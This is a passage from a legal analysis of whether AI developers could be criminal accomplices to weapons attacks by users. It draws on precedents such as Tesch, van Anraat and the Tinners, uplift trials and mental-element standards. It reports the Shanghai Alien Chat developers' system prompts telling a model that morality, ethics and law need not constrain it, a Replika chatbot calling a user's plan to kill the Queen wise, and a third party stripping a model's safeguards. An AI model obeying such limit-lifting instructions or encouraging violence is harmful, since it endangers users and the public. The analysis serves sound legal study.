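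The firm had the exclusive agency for the gas east of the Elbe. It took the orders, and the manufacturer sent the gas straight to the customer. The court still treated the firm's role as supply. It sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death, and the British authorities executed them. According to the report, British jurisdiction rested mainly on the Allies' supreme authority in occupied Germany, and any independent state may also try war criminals in its custody.

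Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses could not be a war crime. The convictions imply that the court rejected this argument, at least for a supplier who knew of the criminal use. AI companies would make a similar argument, since general-purpose models have even more legitimate uses than a pesticide. But the court gave no written reasons, so the case does not establish how far such a defence extends.

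The acquittal of the third man, Joachim Drosihn, may be more useful to the employee in Case C. Drosihn was the firm's senior gassing technician. The judge advocate, who advised the court on law, told its members that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew about how the SS used the gas, unless he could influence or prevent the deliveries. By that reasoning, an engineer who knew a model was dangerous but could not influence its release would not have assisted anyone, while an executive who approved the release might have.

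According to the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient for mustard gas, in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988. He supplied it to Saddam Hussein's government through companies in several countries. Iraqi forces used mustard gas against Iranians and Kurds. Dutch courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide but convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The Dutch Supreme Court based jurisdiction on a provision that let Dutch courts try such war crimes wherever they took place, rather than on his Dutch nationality.

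Van A. received 15 years in prison at trial and 17 on appeal. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands cut this to 16.5 years because the proceedings had taken too long, according to its press report, *conviction Van A. for supplying mustard gas to Saddam Hussein* (2009).

The appeal court found that he had supplied at least 38 per cent of all the thiodiglycol Iraq received from 1980 to 1988, and that from 1985 the regime depended on him completely for new stocks. Few AI companies could be in that position, because a user refused by one model can usually try another.

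The Dutch accomplice provision, Article 48 of the Criminal Code, is wide enough to cover AI advice because it applies to anyone who intentionally provides the "opportunity, means or information" for a crime. The indictment alleged that van Anraat had supplied advice as well as materials, but the appeal court convicted him of providing the opportunity and the means. His case is therefore strong authority that commercial supply can make someone an accomplice to a chemical attack, but weaker authority that providing information alone can.

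### Suppliers of knowledge

Information was a larger part of the help in some cases involving the network around A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold enrichment technology abroad. The case closest to AI assistance is that of Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs, Swiss engineers who worked for the network between 1998 and June 2003. They made or procured equipment for gas centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. Libya was the eventual customer.

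The Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), the judgment of Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court, lists thirteen kinds of help. Some were goods, such as test modules, storage containers and 1,382 valves. Others were tasks a language model can now do or imitate. The Tinners wrote manuals and translated them from English into German, redrew technical drawings from blueprints, and trained mechanics and technicians in Dubai and Turkey. The court did not convict on information alone, but it treated training and the redrawing and digitising of documents, along with the hardware, as part of the procurement of weapons-grade uranium.

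The court convicted all three of promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons and sentenced them to 24, 41 and 50 months, the longest for Urs. AFP's *Switzerland sentences three in Libyan nuclear case* (2012) reported that the father's sentence was suspended. The sons had already spent longer in detention than their sentences required. Part of the conduct took place in Switzerland. For the acts abroad, the statute required Swiss nationality or residence, and the court had no doubt that the men met that condition.

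The Tinners were convicted even though Libya never built a weapon and they had no contact with its regime, dealing instead with Khan and his middleman in Dubai. Inspectors found that Libya had produced no enriched uranium, and the court thought it fairly likely that the Libyan leadership had not made a final decision to arm itself. The court still treated the centrifuges as a means of supporting the manufacture of weapons, because Libya had so much oil and gas that a civilian enrichment programme was practically out of the question. A developer therefore could not escape a similar Swiss charge simply because the user was arrested before finishing anything, or because an intermediary stood between them.

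The judgment is weaker as a precedent because the Tinners agreed to the charges in a shortened procedure, so nobody fully tested how far the verb *fördern* extends. By then, the Swiss government had ordered the destruction of much of the evidence. The court considered the proposed sentences too lenient but accepted them, partly because an ordinary trial might have failed. Ackermann's *Causa Tinner* explains that a refusal would very probably have led to acquittals or ended the proceedings.

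Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, is the closest example of someone punished for providing expertise. Deutsche Welle's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) reports that he admitted advising the Libyans on building a piping system for an enrichment plant. The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes* quotes the prosecutor, who described his contribution as "highly exclusive special knowledge", sold for €3.5 million. According to the Bundesstrafgericht's later summary of the verdict, the Stuttgart court found that he had supported the production of a centrifuge plant in South Africa, mainly through technical help.

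Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that Lerch was sentenced to five and a half years after a plea bargain. An American embassy cable, published in Scoop's *Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal*, records that the rest of his term became probation. The cable says the conviction was for export-control offences, while the article reports that the judge cited both export and weapons laws. Because Lerch had also helped to get equipment to Libya, the case shows that a court will punish technical advice as part of a supply scheme, but not that advice alone would have been enough under the weapons law.

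A later Swiss judgment, the Bundesstrafgericht's *TPF 2014 123* (2014), is more explicit about what counts as help. An engineer had designed a control system for a cascade of 64 centrifuges on Marco Tinner's instructions. Marco testified that he had seen only a block diagram and a rough price. A single judge held that the engineer's work had promoted what the Tinners were doing. He explained that *Fördern* (promoting) covers every form of participation, including preparation and any other way of making a third party's crime easier. It can include conduct that looks like harmless everyday behaviour.

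The judge added that a person can promote another person's act of promoting. Under Swiss law, the length of a chain like the one in Case B therefore does not in itself prevent liability. A prosecutor would still have to prove the required mental element for each person charged, which becomes harder with every step away from the user.

But the engineer went free because, by the dates in the indictment, the Tinners were already working with American intelligence and were no longer committing an offence. The judge held that nobody can be punished for promoting a crime that no one is committing. If the indictment had started a few weeks earlier, this defence might have failed. The same rule would protect a company whose model gave dangerous instructions to an undercover police officer or a safety researcher. Even if the exchange showed that the model was unsafe, there would be no main offence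 for the company to have promoted.

The rule is difficult to reconcile with the Tinners' convictions, since the earlier judgment did not find that anyone had started making a nuclear weapon. One possible explanation is that building enrichment capacity counts as part of manufacture. If so, a conviction in a biological case might not require a finished agent either, but a court would have to decide which steps are part of manufacture and which are only study.

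Every defendant in these cases worked for identifiable customers, usually for years and for a good deal of money. The Tinners and Lerch tailored their work to a particular project. A chatbot also tailors its answers, sometimes over thousands of messages, so its help can look similar. But the company's relationship with the person it helps is very different, because it may have millions of users and not know what most of them want. That difference matters most for the mental element. It is also why none of these judgments settles whether a company that offers a general service assists each criminal who uses it.

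### What uplift trials have measured

Even if a model's answer is the right kind of help, it must have contributed something. Uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without a model, seem the most relevant evidence of this, though results published in 2025 and 2026 vary enormously with the task.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while plans by those using Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic treated this result as a reason for stronger safeguards, but the participants did not try to carry out their plans.

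*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The problems tested knowledge and reasoning, which language models are best at supplying, and again required no laboratory work.

The research organisation Active Site ran a laboratory trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that were harmless in themselves but together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of the group with models completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group that used the internet without them. Too few people succeeded for the difference to be meaningful.

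The results for individual tasks were more informative. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. If the models had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about six times in a hundred. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced success, to 2.62. They also found that participants with models probably got further through the intermediate steps.

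The trials suggest that models in 2025 helped novices a great deal with written tasks and perhaps modestly with laboratory work. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results probably understate the help a user could get today. The trial conditions also differ from those of a real crime. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting noted that people can move between several models and connect them to other tools, and no trial of a single model has measured the combined help an offender could get this way.

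### Why an average does not settle one person's case

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with the same background and give half of them a model. Ten of the 100 people without the model complete a difficult task, compared with fifteen of the 100 who have it. If the trial has no errors and the difference is real, the model raised the success rate by half.

Suppose U, the user in Case A, is one of the fifteen, and a prosecutor claims that he would have failed without the model. If the model never made anyone worse at the task, about ten of the fifteen would have succeeded anyway, and the other five succeeded because of it. The chance that U is one of those five is one third, which is too low to support a conviction.

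In general, if the success rate is *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it, and the model never does harm, the share of successful users who needed it is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

In the example this is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.15, which is one third. The success rate must double for the share to reach one half, the level at which a civil court might find it more likely than not that the model made the difference. Courts don't put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a share of 95 per cent would require a twentyfold increase, for example from one success in 100 attempts to 20. No increase in the trials described above came close to that. Some of their ratios also don't fit the formula, because a score of 63 per cent on a written plan is not a 63 per cent chance of success.

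The assumption that the model never does harm is also doubtful, since models sometimes give wrong advice. Suppose it misled four people who would otherwise have succeeded. Then six of the fifteen successful users would have managed without it and nine needed it, so the chance that U needed it rises to 60 per cent, even though the trial's totals are the same. Comparing two averages cannot show how many people the model helped and how many it hindered, let alone whether U needed it.

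The rate for novices is also the wrong starting point if U has a doctorate in microbiology. His conversation history would be much better evidence than any trial on other people. It might show that he was stuck on a step and received an answer that matches an entry in a notebook police later found. A hosted service may keep this history, but the company abroad would have to hand it over. If the model ran on his own computer, investigators would depend on what he left there.

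### How much contribution accomplice law requires

In most of the systems discussed here, the prosecutor does not have to prove that U would have failed without the model. If that proof were required, the points above would be a serious obstacle. According to the International Crimes Database's summary, *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the Hague appeal court did not require help to be indispensable. It was enough that the help promoted the offence or made it easier to commit.

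Suppose U's records show that he used the model to correct a mistake in his procedure. A textbook he owned would have given him the same correction after a week of reading. His chance of eventual success was the same with or without the model, so by one measure it gave him no uplift. But it saved him a week, which could be enough under the Dutch test because it made the crime easier. Accomplice law is mainly concerned with the help a person actually received and used, whereas uplift depends on what he could have done without it.

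Swiss law is somewhat stricter. The Bundesstrafgericht requires that the main offender would have acted differently without the help. The week saved would probably satisfy that, since U acted sooner and in a different way than he would have alone. Some Swiss scholars also require that the help in itself raised the risk that the crime would succeed. Trials measure changes in risk, so they could help a prosecutor show this if their participants resemble the accused's user. The textbook owner's case would be much less clear under this added requirement.

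English and American law require less. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove assistance or encouragement, but need not prove that it affected the outcome. The US Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that a person can aid a crime by helping with only one part of it, and that the amount of help does not matter. Under either approach, a few useful answers might be enough assistance. Courts would then have to distinguish criminals from ordinary suppliers almost entirely by the mental element, so companies have a strong interest in keeping it strict.

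Some statutes do not require the help to have any effect. Section 842(p), for example, punishes distributing the information whether or not anyone succeeds with it. Under section 47(3) of the British Act, the prosecutor must prove that the act facilitated someone's nuclear capability, so an answer that was wrong, or that the user never read, would not count. But the prosecutor need not prove that the new capability led to a weapon.

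A company might also argue that its help made no difference because another model would have given the same answer. Courts have given such arguments little weight. Tesch's lawyer asked for a lighter sentence on the ground that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means, and the court still sentenced him to death. The Dutch appeal court held that van Anraat's part would remain important even if Iraq had also received the chemical from Britain. The argument has some force for a company that supplied one minor answer among hundreds from several sources, because it might be hard to show that the answer made anything easier. But if the records show that U relied on the answer, the company still supplied it, even if a rival chatbot would have given him the same one.

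The size of the contribution still affects the sentence. Under the Dutch code, an accomplice's maximum penalty is a third lower than the main offender's, with a separate limit of 15 years where the crime carries life. Van Anraat's sentence exceeded that limit only because he had committed several offences. In the Tinner case, the Swiss court observed that spreading such weapons usually takes many people, so anyone without a leading role can make only a limited contribution. It considered how important the training and components were, how long the work lasted and how far Libya was from having a bomb. A court could weigh a model's contribution in much the same way. It could use the user's records to establish what help he received and, cautiously, experimental trials to judge how valuable that help was likely to be.

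## Must the developer have intended or known that a weapon would be built?

A company's AI can make a poisoner's work easier without anyone at the company knowing that he exists. Because even slight help is often enough for accomplice liability, most cases against a developer would depend on the mental element, which is what the accused must have intended, known, suspected or overlooked to be guilty.

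Prosecutors have to prove that a person had the required intent or knowledge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was wise and that he could do it. Krook thinks a human who gave the same replies would probably have been guilty as an accomplice. The judge did not focus on Replika's liability, and the chatbot's replies alone would not have shown what anyone at the company intended.

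At a large company, knowledge of the danger may be split among employees. One may have read the test results, another may have seen a suspicious conversation, and a third may have approved the release. American law makes a company answerable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. In 1987, a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees of a bank knew. Courts in other legal systems are more likely to look for one person, often a senior one, who had the entire mental state the crime requires.

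The table lists the main standards roughly from hardest to easiest to prove. The Rome Statute, in the first row, is the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| Standard | Where it applies | What P would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | American accomplice liability, on the usual reading; Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c) | The company meant its help to further the crime |
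| Knowledge | Accomplice liability in customary international law | The company knew it was helping with the crime |
| Reason to believe | UK 2001 Act, s. 47(3), for nuclear weapons | The company knew, or had grounds to believe, that its act would add to someone's nuclear capability |
| Recklessness | Some homicide offences and war crimes | The company saw a serious risk and took it without justification |
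| Negligence | Swiss War Material Act, Art. 34(3) | The company failed to take proper care |

### Purpose

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* gives the usual American rule that a helper must take a deliberate step to further the crime and want the crime to succeed. The company in Case A took a subscription fee from U, the user, but that doesn't show it wanted him to poison anyone, and an attack would probably do the company enormous damage. The original developer in Case B received no fee from him at all. Unless P finds something unusual in the company's records, a charge that requires purpose fails in both cases.

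American law is a little less settled than this suggests. In *Rosemond*, the Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of its circumstances has the necessary intent. It expressly left open the case of a gun dealer who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the gun will be used. If an employee read U's plans and the company kept serving him, the company would be in much the same position as the dealer.

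The American offence of teaching or distributing weapons information, section 842(p), requires that the accused either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. A general awareness that some readers may be dangerous is not enough.

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute also requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that this requirement applies to the act of helping, and that the helper need not share every intention of the main offender. In a genocide case, for example, the helper need only know that the offender aims to destroy a group and intend to assist him.

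Coco also points to Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. A supplier can be guilty if it contributes intentionally and knows what the group intends, even if it does not share the aim. He gives the example of a technology company that keeps maintaining an AI system for a client despite knowing the client's criminal plans. The provision might apply if U belonged to an armed group and the company knew the group's plans. It would not apply if U acted alone, and an attack like the one in Case A would often fall outside the ICC's jurisdiction anyway. Coco's analysis covers war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, not peacetime weapons offences.

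### What prosecutors have used to prove purpose

Companies seldom write down that they want their customers to commit crimes, so prosecutors have to infer intent from how the business operates. *Artificial Guilt* compares two American prosecutions to show how that inference can succeed or fail.

Backpage was a website for classified advertisements, many of them for prostitution. The US Department of Justice seized it in 2018 and charged seven people with facilitating prostitution, among other offences. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit wording from advertisements before publishing them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. The company also capped the number of reports it sent to a national centre for missing and exploited children. Two officers pleaded guilty and testified against the others, and three more were convicted at trial.

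In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned the company about the trade, and that it kept shipping after learning that some pharmacy operators had been arrested or convicted. FedEx pleaded not guilty. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without giving a reason. The judge had just asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and never told it to stop.

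Just Security's guide draws three factors from the comparison. The first is how detailed and specific the help was. Backpage's staff edited individual advertisements, while FedEx moved parcels. The second is whether the help mainly benefited criminals or went to everyone on the same terms. The third is whether the company shaped its product and strategy around the illegal trade, as Backpage allegedly did when it pursued prostitution advertising after its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section.

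The first factor seems to count against the company in Case A, because a chatbot can work through one user's technical problem more closely than any Backpage employee worked on an advertisement. But no employee chose to give U that help, so its detail is much weaker evidence of anyone's intentions. The other two factors favour the company, which offers everyone the same general-purpose service and does not seek out poisoners. In Case B, they favour the original developer even more strongly. They could count against the third party that removed the safeguards, especially if it advertised that the altered model would help with crimes.

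The factors come from the guide's own reading of two cases, and no court has adopted them as a test. The Backpage defendants were charged under a statute with its own intent requirement, not with aiding someone else's crime. The FedEx prosecution collapsed without a ruling, which may show only that the official warnings were less clear than prosecutors claimed in the indictment.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, gives the guide firmer support. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The US Supreme Court ruled for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and that providing a generic service that criminals misuse does not normally meet that test. A developer would argue that a criminal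 court should require at least as much as a civil one. P could answer that the platforms only carried the group's messages, whereas the company's model wrote the instructions. That difference is relevant to how much the company helped, but it doesn't show that anyone there wanted to help.

Official American policy has been similar. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that developers of neutral tools who lack criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about cryptocurrency software, but said the law was the same for every technology. His remarks would most help the developer in Case B, because he specifically mentioned people who contribute code to open-source projects. They don't bind American courts, let alone P.

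### Knowledge

P's case is stronger if its law requires only knowledge. Coco explains that under customary international law, as several war crimes tribunals have applied it, a person is liable for deliberately giving help that they know assists a crime. The appeals judges in *Tadić*, a leading case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, said that awareness of the crime's essential elements is enough. The help can also be remote from the crime in place and time, so having trained the model abroad a year earlier would not by itself protect a developer.

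English law has long treated indifferent suppliers in a similar way. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who sells a gun, knowing the buyer wants it for a murder, can be an accomplice even if he cares only about profit. On that approach, the company in Case A could be guilty if a responsible employee understood what U was doing and let the service continue.

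Van Anraat's case shows how closely a supplier's knowledge must match the crime charged. He faced war crimes and genocide charges for selling the same chemical to Iraq. The war crimes conviction rested on his knowledge that Iraq was using the chemical for mustard gas. The genocide charge failed because the evidence did not show that he knew of any plan to destroy a group.

When the ICC requires knowledge, it has usually demanded a high degree of certainty. Coco thinks this will be hard to prove in AI cases, because complex systems do not always behave as their makers expect. A developer can say with some justification that it did not know what its model would tell U. That defence would be weaker if the developer had asked the model the same questions in testing and received the same answers.

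One of Coco's examples seems to help P, but its facts differ from those of Cases A and B. An intelligence officer oversees an AI system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer does not want anyone persecuted but knows that the system is biased and could easily be misused, and the government later uses it to round people up. Coco thinks the officer might be guilty under a knowledge standard, though not under a purpose standard. The officer works for the government that detains the victims and knows who will use the system, whereas the company in Case A has millions of customers and the developer in Case B has no direct contact with the people who eventually run its model.

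### Reason to believe and recklessness

Section 47(3) of the British Act is easier to satisfy. The accused must act "knowing or having reason to believe" that the act will facilitate another person's nuclear capability. British courts might read this to cover someone who never considered the danger, if the facts available to him would have led a reasonable person to believe it existed. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), the UK Supreme Court read the similar phrase "reasonable cause to suspect" in a terrorist funding offence that way.

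The section concerns the effect of the act, so the United Kingdom would not have to prove that the company knew the user wanted a bomb. A company whose tests showed that its model could solve difficult problems in weapon design might have reason to believe that answering such questions adds to someone's capability. The company could reply that someone with no nuclear material gains very little capability from a conversation. That would be a good answer for most lone users, but a much weaker one if the user worked for a government programme that already had the material.

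Recklessness means seeing a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. It is stricter than a "reason to believe" standard because the person must actually have noticed the risk, but looser because the harm can be well short of likely. Recklessness is not normally enough under the Rome Statute, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for the war crime of attacking civilians.

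Swiss and German law use a related idea, conditional intent. Under the Swiss Criminal Code, a person acts wilfully if he considers an outcome possible and accepts it. The main offence of promoting weapons work, which carries a maximum of ten years, applies to anyone who acts wilfully. A developer that foresaw its model helping a poisoner and released it regardless could face this charge, even if it hoped for a better outcome. A developer that recognised the danger but genuinely trusted its safeguards to prevent the harm would be at most negligent. P would have to prove which state of mind the company's managers had, probably from their emails and how much work they put into the safeguards.

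American prosecutors have sometimes tried to avoid accomplice law by charging a manufacturer with reckless homicide for its own conduct. *Artificial Guilt* recounts the case of the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank caught fire in a crash that killed three people. Indiana prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew of the defect and saved money by not fixing it, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead, who had been streaming a television programme.

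Recklessness can also support a murder charge. In *People v. Knoller*, California's Supreme Court held that the malice required for second-degree murder can come from awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been involved in about thirty incidents before they killed a neighbour, and people had repeatedly told her to muzzle and train them. The guide suggests that a developer might be similarly exposed if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and chose not to add feasible, widely used safeguards.

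The comparison is imperfect because U decided to commit murder in Case A, whereas nobody made such a decision between Knoller's carelessness and the death. Many courts hesitate to hold one person responsible for a homicide that another freely chose to commit, even if the first recklessly made it easier. P would have an easier task under an offence that punishes reckless assistance itself, but few of the offences discussed here do.

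### Can a company assist by negligence in Swiss law?

Negligence is the loosest standard in the table, since the accused may not have noticed the risk. Coco notes that international criminal law generally does not punish it. Switzerland does punish negligence in weapons offences. Article 34(3) of the *Federal Act of 13 December 1996 on War Material* sets a maximum of one year in prison, or a fine, if "the act is committed through negligence". The text does not specify whether this includes negligently helping someone else.

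The wording of the War Material Act favours Switzerland. Article 34(1) refers to "any of the following acts" and lists making or acquiring the weapons, inciting someone to do so, and assisting. "The act" in Article 34(3) can naturally refer to any of these. The Act's structure also supports this reading. The general part of the Swiss Criminal Code requires an accomplice to help wilfully, but the War Material Act makes assisting a separate offence, so the general rule may not apply.

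There are good reasons to doubt this reading. A person can hardly incite someone by negligence, which suggests that parliament did not think of the third paragraph as covering the whole list. The verb *fördern*, to promote, also implies some awareness of what one is promoting. The Bundesstrafgericht has held that promoting can include apparently harmless everyday behaviour, so if negligence were enough, a shop that sold glassware without asking enough questions could be committing a weapons offence.

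German law addresses negligent promotion more clearly than Swiss law. Its law on weapons of war punishes people who make the weapons through ordinary negligence, but it punishes those who promote someone else's work only if they were at least *leichtfertig*, which is close to grossly negligent. A Swiss court could treat this as evidence that negligent promotion is a workable offence, or that a legislature would create the offence explicitly if it wanted one. The Tinners' convictions don't settle whether Swiss law covers negligent promotion, because the Tinners promoted the Libyan programme wilfully.

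If the offence extends to careless help, P must still show what a careful company would have done. In Case A, P could compare the company with its competitors and ask whether it tested the model for weapons risks, refused obvious requests for weapons help and reviewed suspicious accounts. A company that did none of this in 2026 would struggle to argue that it was careful. In Case B, P would probably have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless, because the developer could do little afterwards. That is a broader claim, and a court might leave the question to parliament.

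### Does a dangerous test result amount to knowledge?

Some developers test whether their models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and set thresholds that trigger stronger protections. Anthropic applied such protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make these weapons. A developer that makes such a statement shows that it is aware of a risk, but does not confirm that the danger is real.

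Suppose the company in Case A had gone further and concluded that its model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, but had released it anyway, and U had then used it. P would argue that the company knew what it was helping with. The company would reply that it knew what its model could do but knew nothing about U.

P's best argument relies on numbers. A man who leaves a bomb on a train knows that he will kill people, even if he cannot name them. In the same way, a company with enough users might know that it will help someone build a weapon. Imagine that ten of its users want such help, and that its safeguards stop each of them with probability *r*. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

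1 − *r*¹⁰.

If would-be poisoners make ten independent attempts to get help from an AI model with no safeguards, at least one will certainly succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent if safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, and about 10 per cent if they stop ninety-nine in a hundred. A company without safeguards could therefore be practically certain that it would assist a would-be poisoner, and many courts treat practical certainty as knowledge.

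English case law gives P some further support. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), the accused supplied cutting equipment that thieves used to break into a bank. The court held that he could be guilty without knowing which bank they would rob or when, provided he knew they intended a crime of that type. Coco describes a similar rule under which people who instigate international crimes need not know the exact circumstances or even who will carry out the crime.

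The company can strongly object that the calculation assumes ten users want a weapon, which the safety test did not establish. The test measured what the model can do when somebody asks, and the number of users who will ask with serious intent is mostly guesswork. If the chance that the service has even one such user is only one in a hundred, the company cannot be certain of helping anyone, however dangerous the model is. A record of many blocked attempts would greatly improve P's estimate, but it would also show that the safeguards were working.

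*Bainbridge* also helps P less than it first appears, because the supplier knew something about the people he supplied, even though he did not know the details of the burglary. The company may know the type of crime but nothing about the criminal.

The more basic objection is that accomplice liability can make the company guilty of U's own crime and expose it to much the same penalty. If general knowledge were enough, many businesses that serve the public could become accomplices. A large telephone company, for example, is practically certain that some customers will use its network to arrange murders. P can point out that a telephone company does not explain how to commit the murder, and that few products could contribute to as many deaths as an AI model could. Those differences may justify a special offence for dangerous releases, with its own penalty, but they are a weaker reason to say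 that the AI company took part in a particular attack it knew nothing about.

On balance, the company has the better argument where the offence requires knowledge of a particular crime or recipient. The test result is much stronger evidence of recklessness or negligence, because it shows that the company saw the danger or could easily have seen it. If the test concerned nuclear weapons, the result could also satisfy the "reason to believe" requirement of the British nuclear offence.

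Whether general knowledge is enough matters most in Case B. A hosted service may later learn about U from his conversations, but the developer of published weights will probably never learn more than it knew on the day of release. That developer is nearly immune from charges that require knowledge unless general knowledge is enough, in which case it could be exposed to them for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model.

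### Safeguards, warnings and wilful blindness

Good safeguards help a company under every standard. They are evidence that it neither wanted the crime nor accepted it as a consequence of doing business, and they lower the risk of the crime, which makes it harder to call the company reckless. Installing them does prove that the company recognised the danger, as P might argue, but a court that held this against the company would be punishing it for taking precautions. A company that weakened its safeguards because it was losing customers over refusals would be in a far worse position, particularly if its staff had objected.

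The effect of a warning depends on its content. An outside researcher's report that the model answers questions about toxins adds to the company's general knowledge. A message from the police in P naming U's account gives the company specific knowledge, and if it keeps serving him, P could probably prove an offence that requires knowledge. The FedEx prosecution suggests that warnings may still not be enough to prove purpose, at least if officials never told the company to stop.

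Automated warnings are harder to classify. If a program flags U's conversation and puts it in a queue that nobody reads until after the attack, the company had the information before the attack, but no employee knew it. P would do better to argue that the company was negligent to leave the queue unread, unless P can show that managers had a bad reason for leaving it unread.

Courts call it wilful blindness when the accused deliberately avoids learning a fact. American courts treat the accused as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who stopped the review of flagged conversations because the last batch had included weapons plans would come close to this. A company that deleted conversations for ordinary privacy reasons would not, even though it ended up knowing equally little. Publishing weights would not normally count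 either. The developer in Case B cannot see its users, but that is a consequence of publishing, and P would have to prove that the developer published the weights in order to avoid knowing.

### Florida and Shanghai

Two criminal matters involving AI companies show where prosecutors look for evidence of intent and knowledge. Neither concerns chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Florida began investigating OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of the shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes Attorney General Uthmeier's theory that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal in the first degree under Florida law. He conceded that applying this to a language model was "uncharted territory". His office later extended the inquiry to the killing of two doctoral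 students at the University of South Florida. The suspect in that case had asked ChatGPT three days earlier how to dispose of a body, according to court records described in Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

The state still has to connect those conversations to the state of mind of someone at OpenAI. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier was asking how much executives knew about the crimes and how involved they were. His office also subpoenaed the company's policies on reporting crimes to the police. Mondaq's analysis of the case infers that he wants evidence of risks the company knew about, design choices it made despite them, and public statements that differed from its internal view. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led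 lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state's separate civil suit accuses OpenAI of disregarding safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Even if that is true, general warnings would not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about this gunman.

OpenAI has told a federal court, in civil suits by survivors and victims' families, that it could not have known what the man accused of the FSU shooting planned. It also says it identified his account after the shooting and gave the information to the police, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. If no employee had seen the conversations before then, a charge that requires knowledge of his plan looks very weak. The accused man did ask when the student union was busiest and how many victims would attract media attention, so prosecutors might argue that a careful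 company would have noticed. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court on 25 November to dismiss the amended suits. By early December, no criminal charges against the company were publicly known. Uthmeier had called for new criminal penalties for AI companies, which may mean he doubts the present law is enough.

Prosecutors in Shanghai had much more direct evidence. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, an article in a trade publication, describes the case of Alien Chat, a companion app with 116,000 registered users. In September 2025, a district court sentenced one of its two developers to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on existing language models and written its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's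 answers. In those prompts, they allowed explicit sexual content and told the model that morality, ethics and law need not constrain it. The court examined 12,495 segments of conversation from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 as obscene.

The developers appealed, arguing that the instructions were meant to make conversations livelier and that the underlying foreign models tended to produce explicit replies anyway. By early 2026, the appeal court had postponed the hearing to obtain expert evidence on what had caused the explicit replies. The same issue could arise in Case B, where a court might have to separate the effects of the original training from those of the third party's changes.

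If the conviction stands, it is a useful example of proving intent from how someone configured a model, but it is much less useful against the company in Case A, which told its model to refuse such requests. The Shanghai developers were also convicted of producing the material themselves, and nobody charged their users, so the court did not have to decide what a helper must know about another person's crime.

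### Would punishing knowledge discourage testing?

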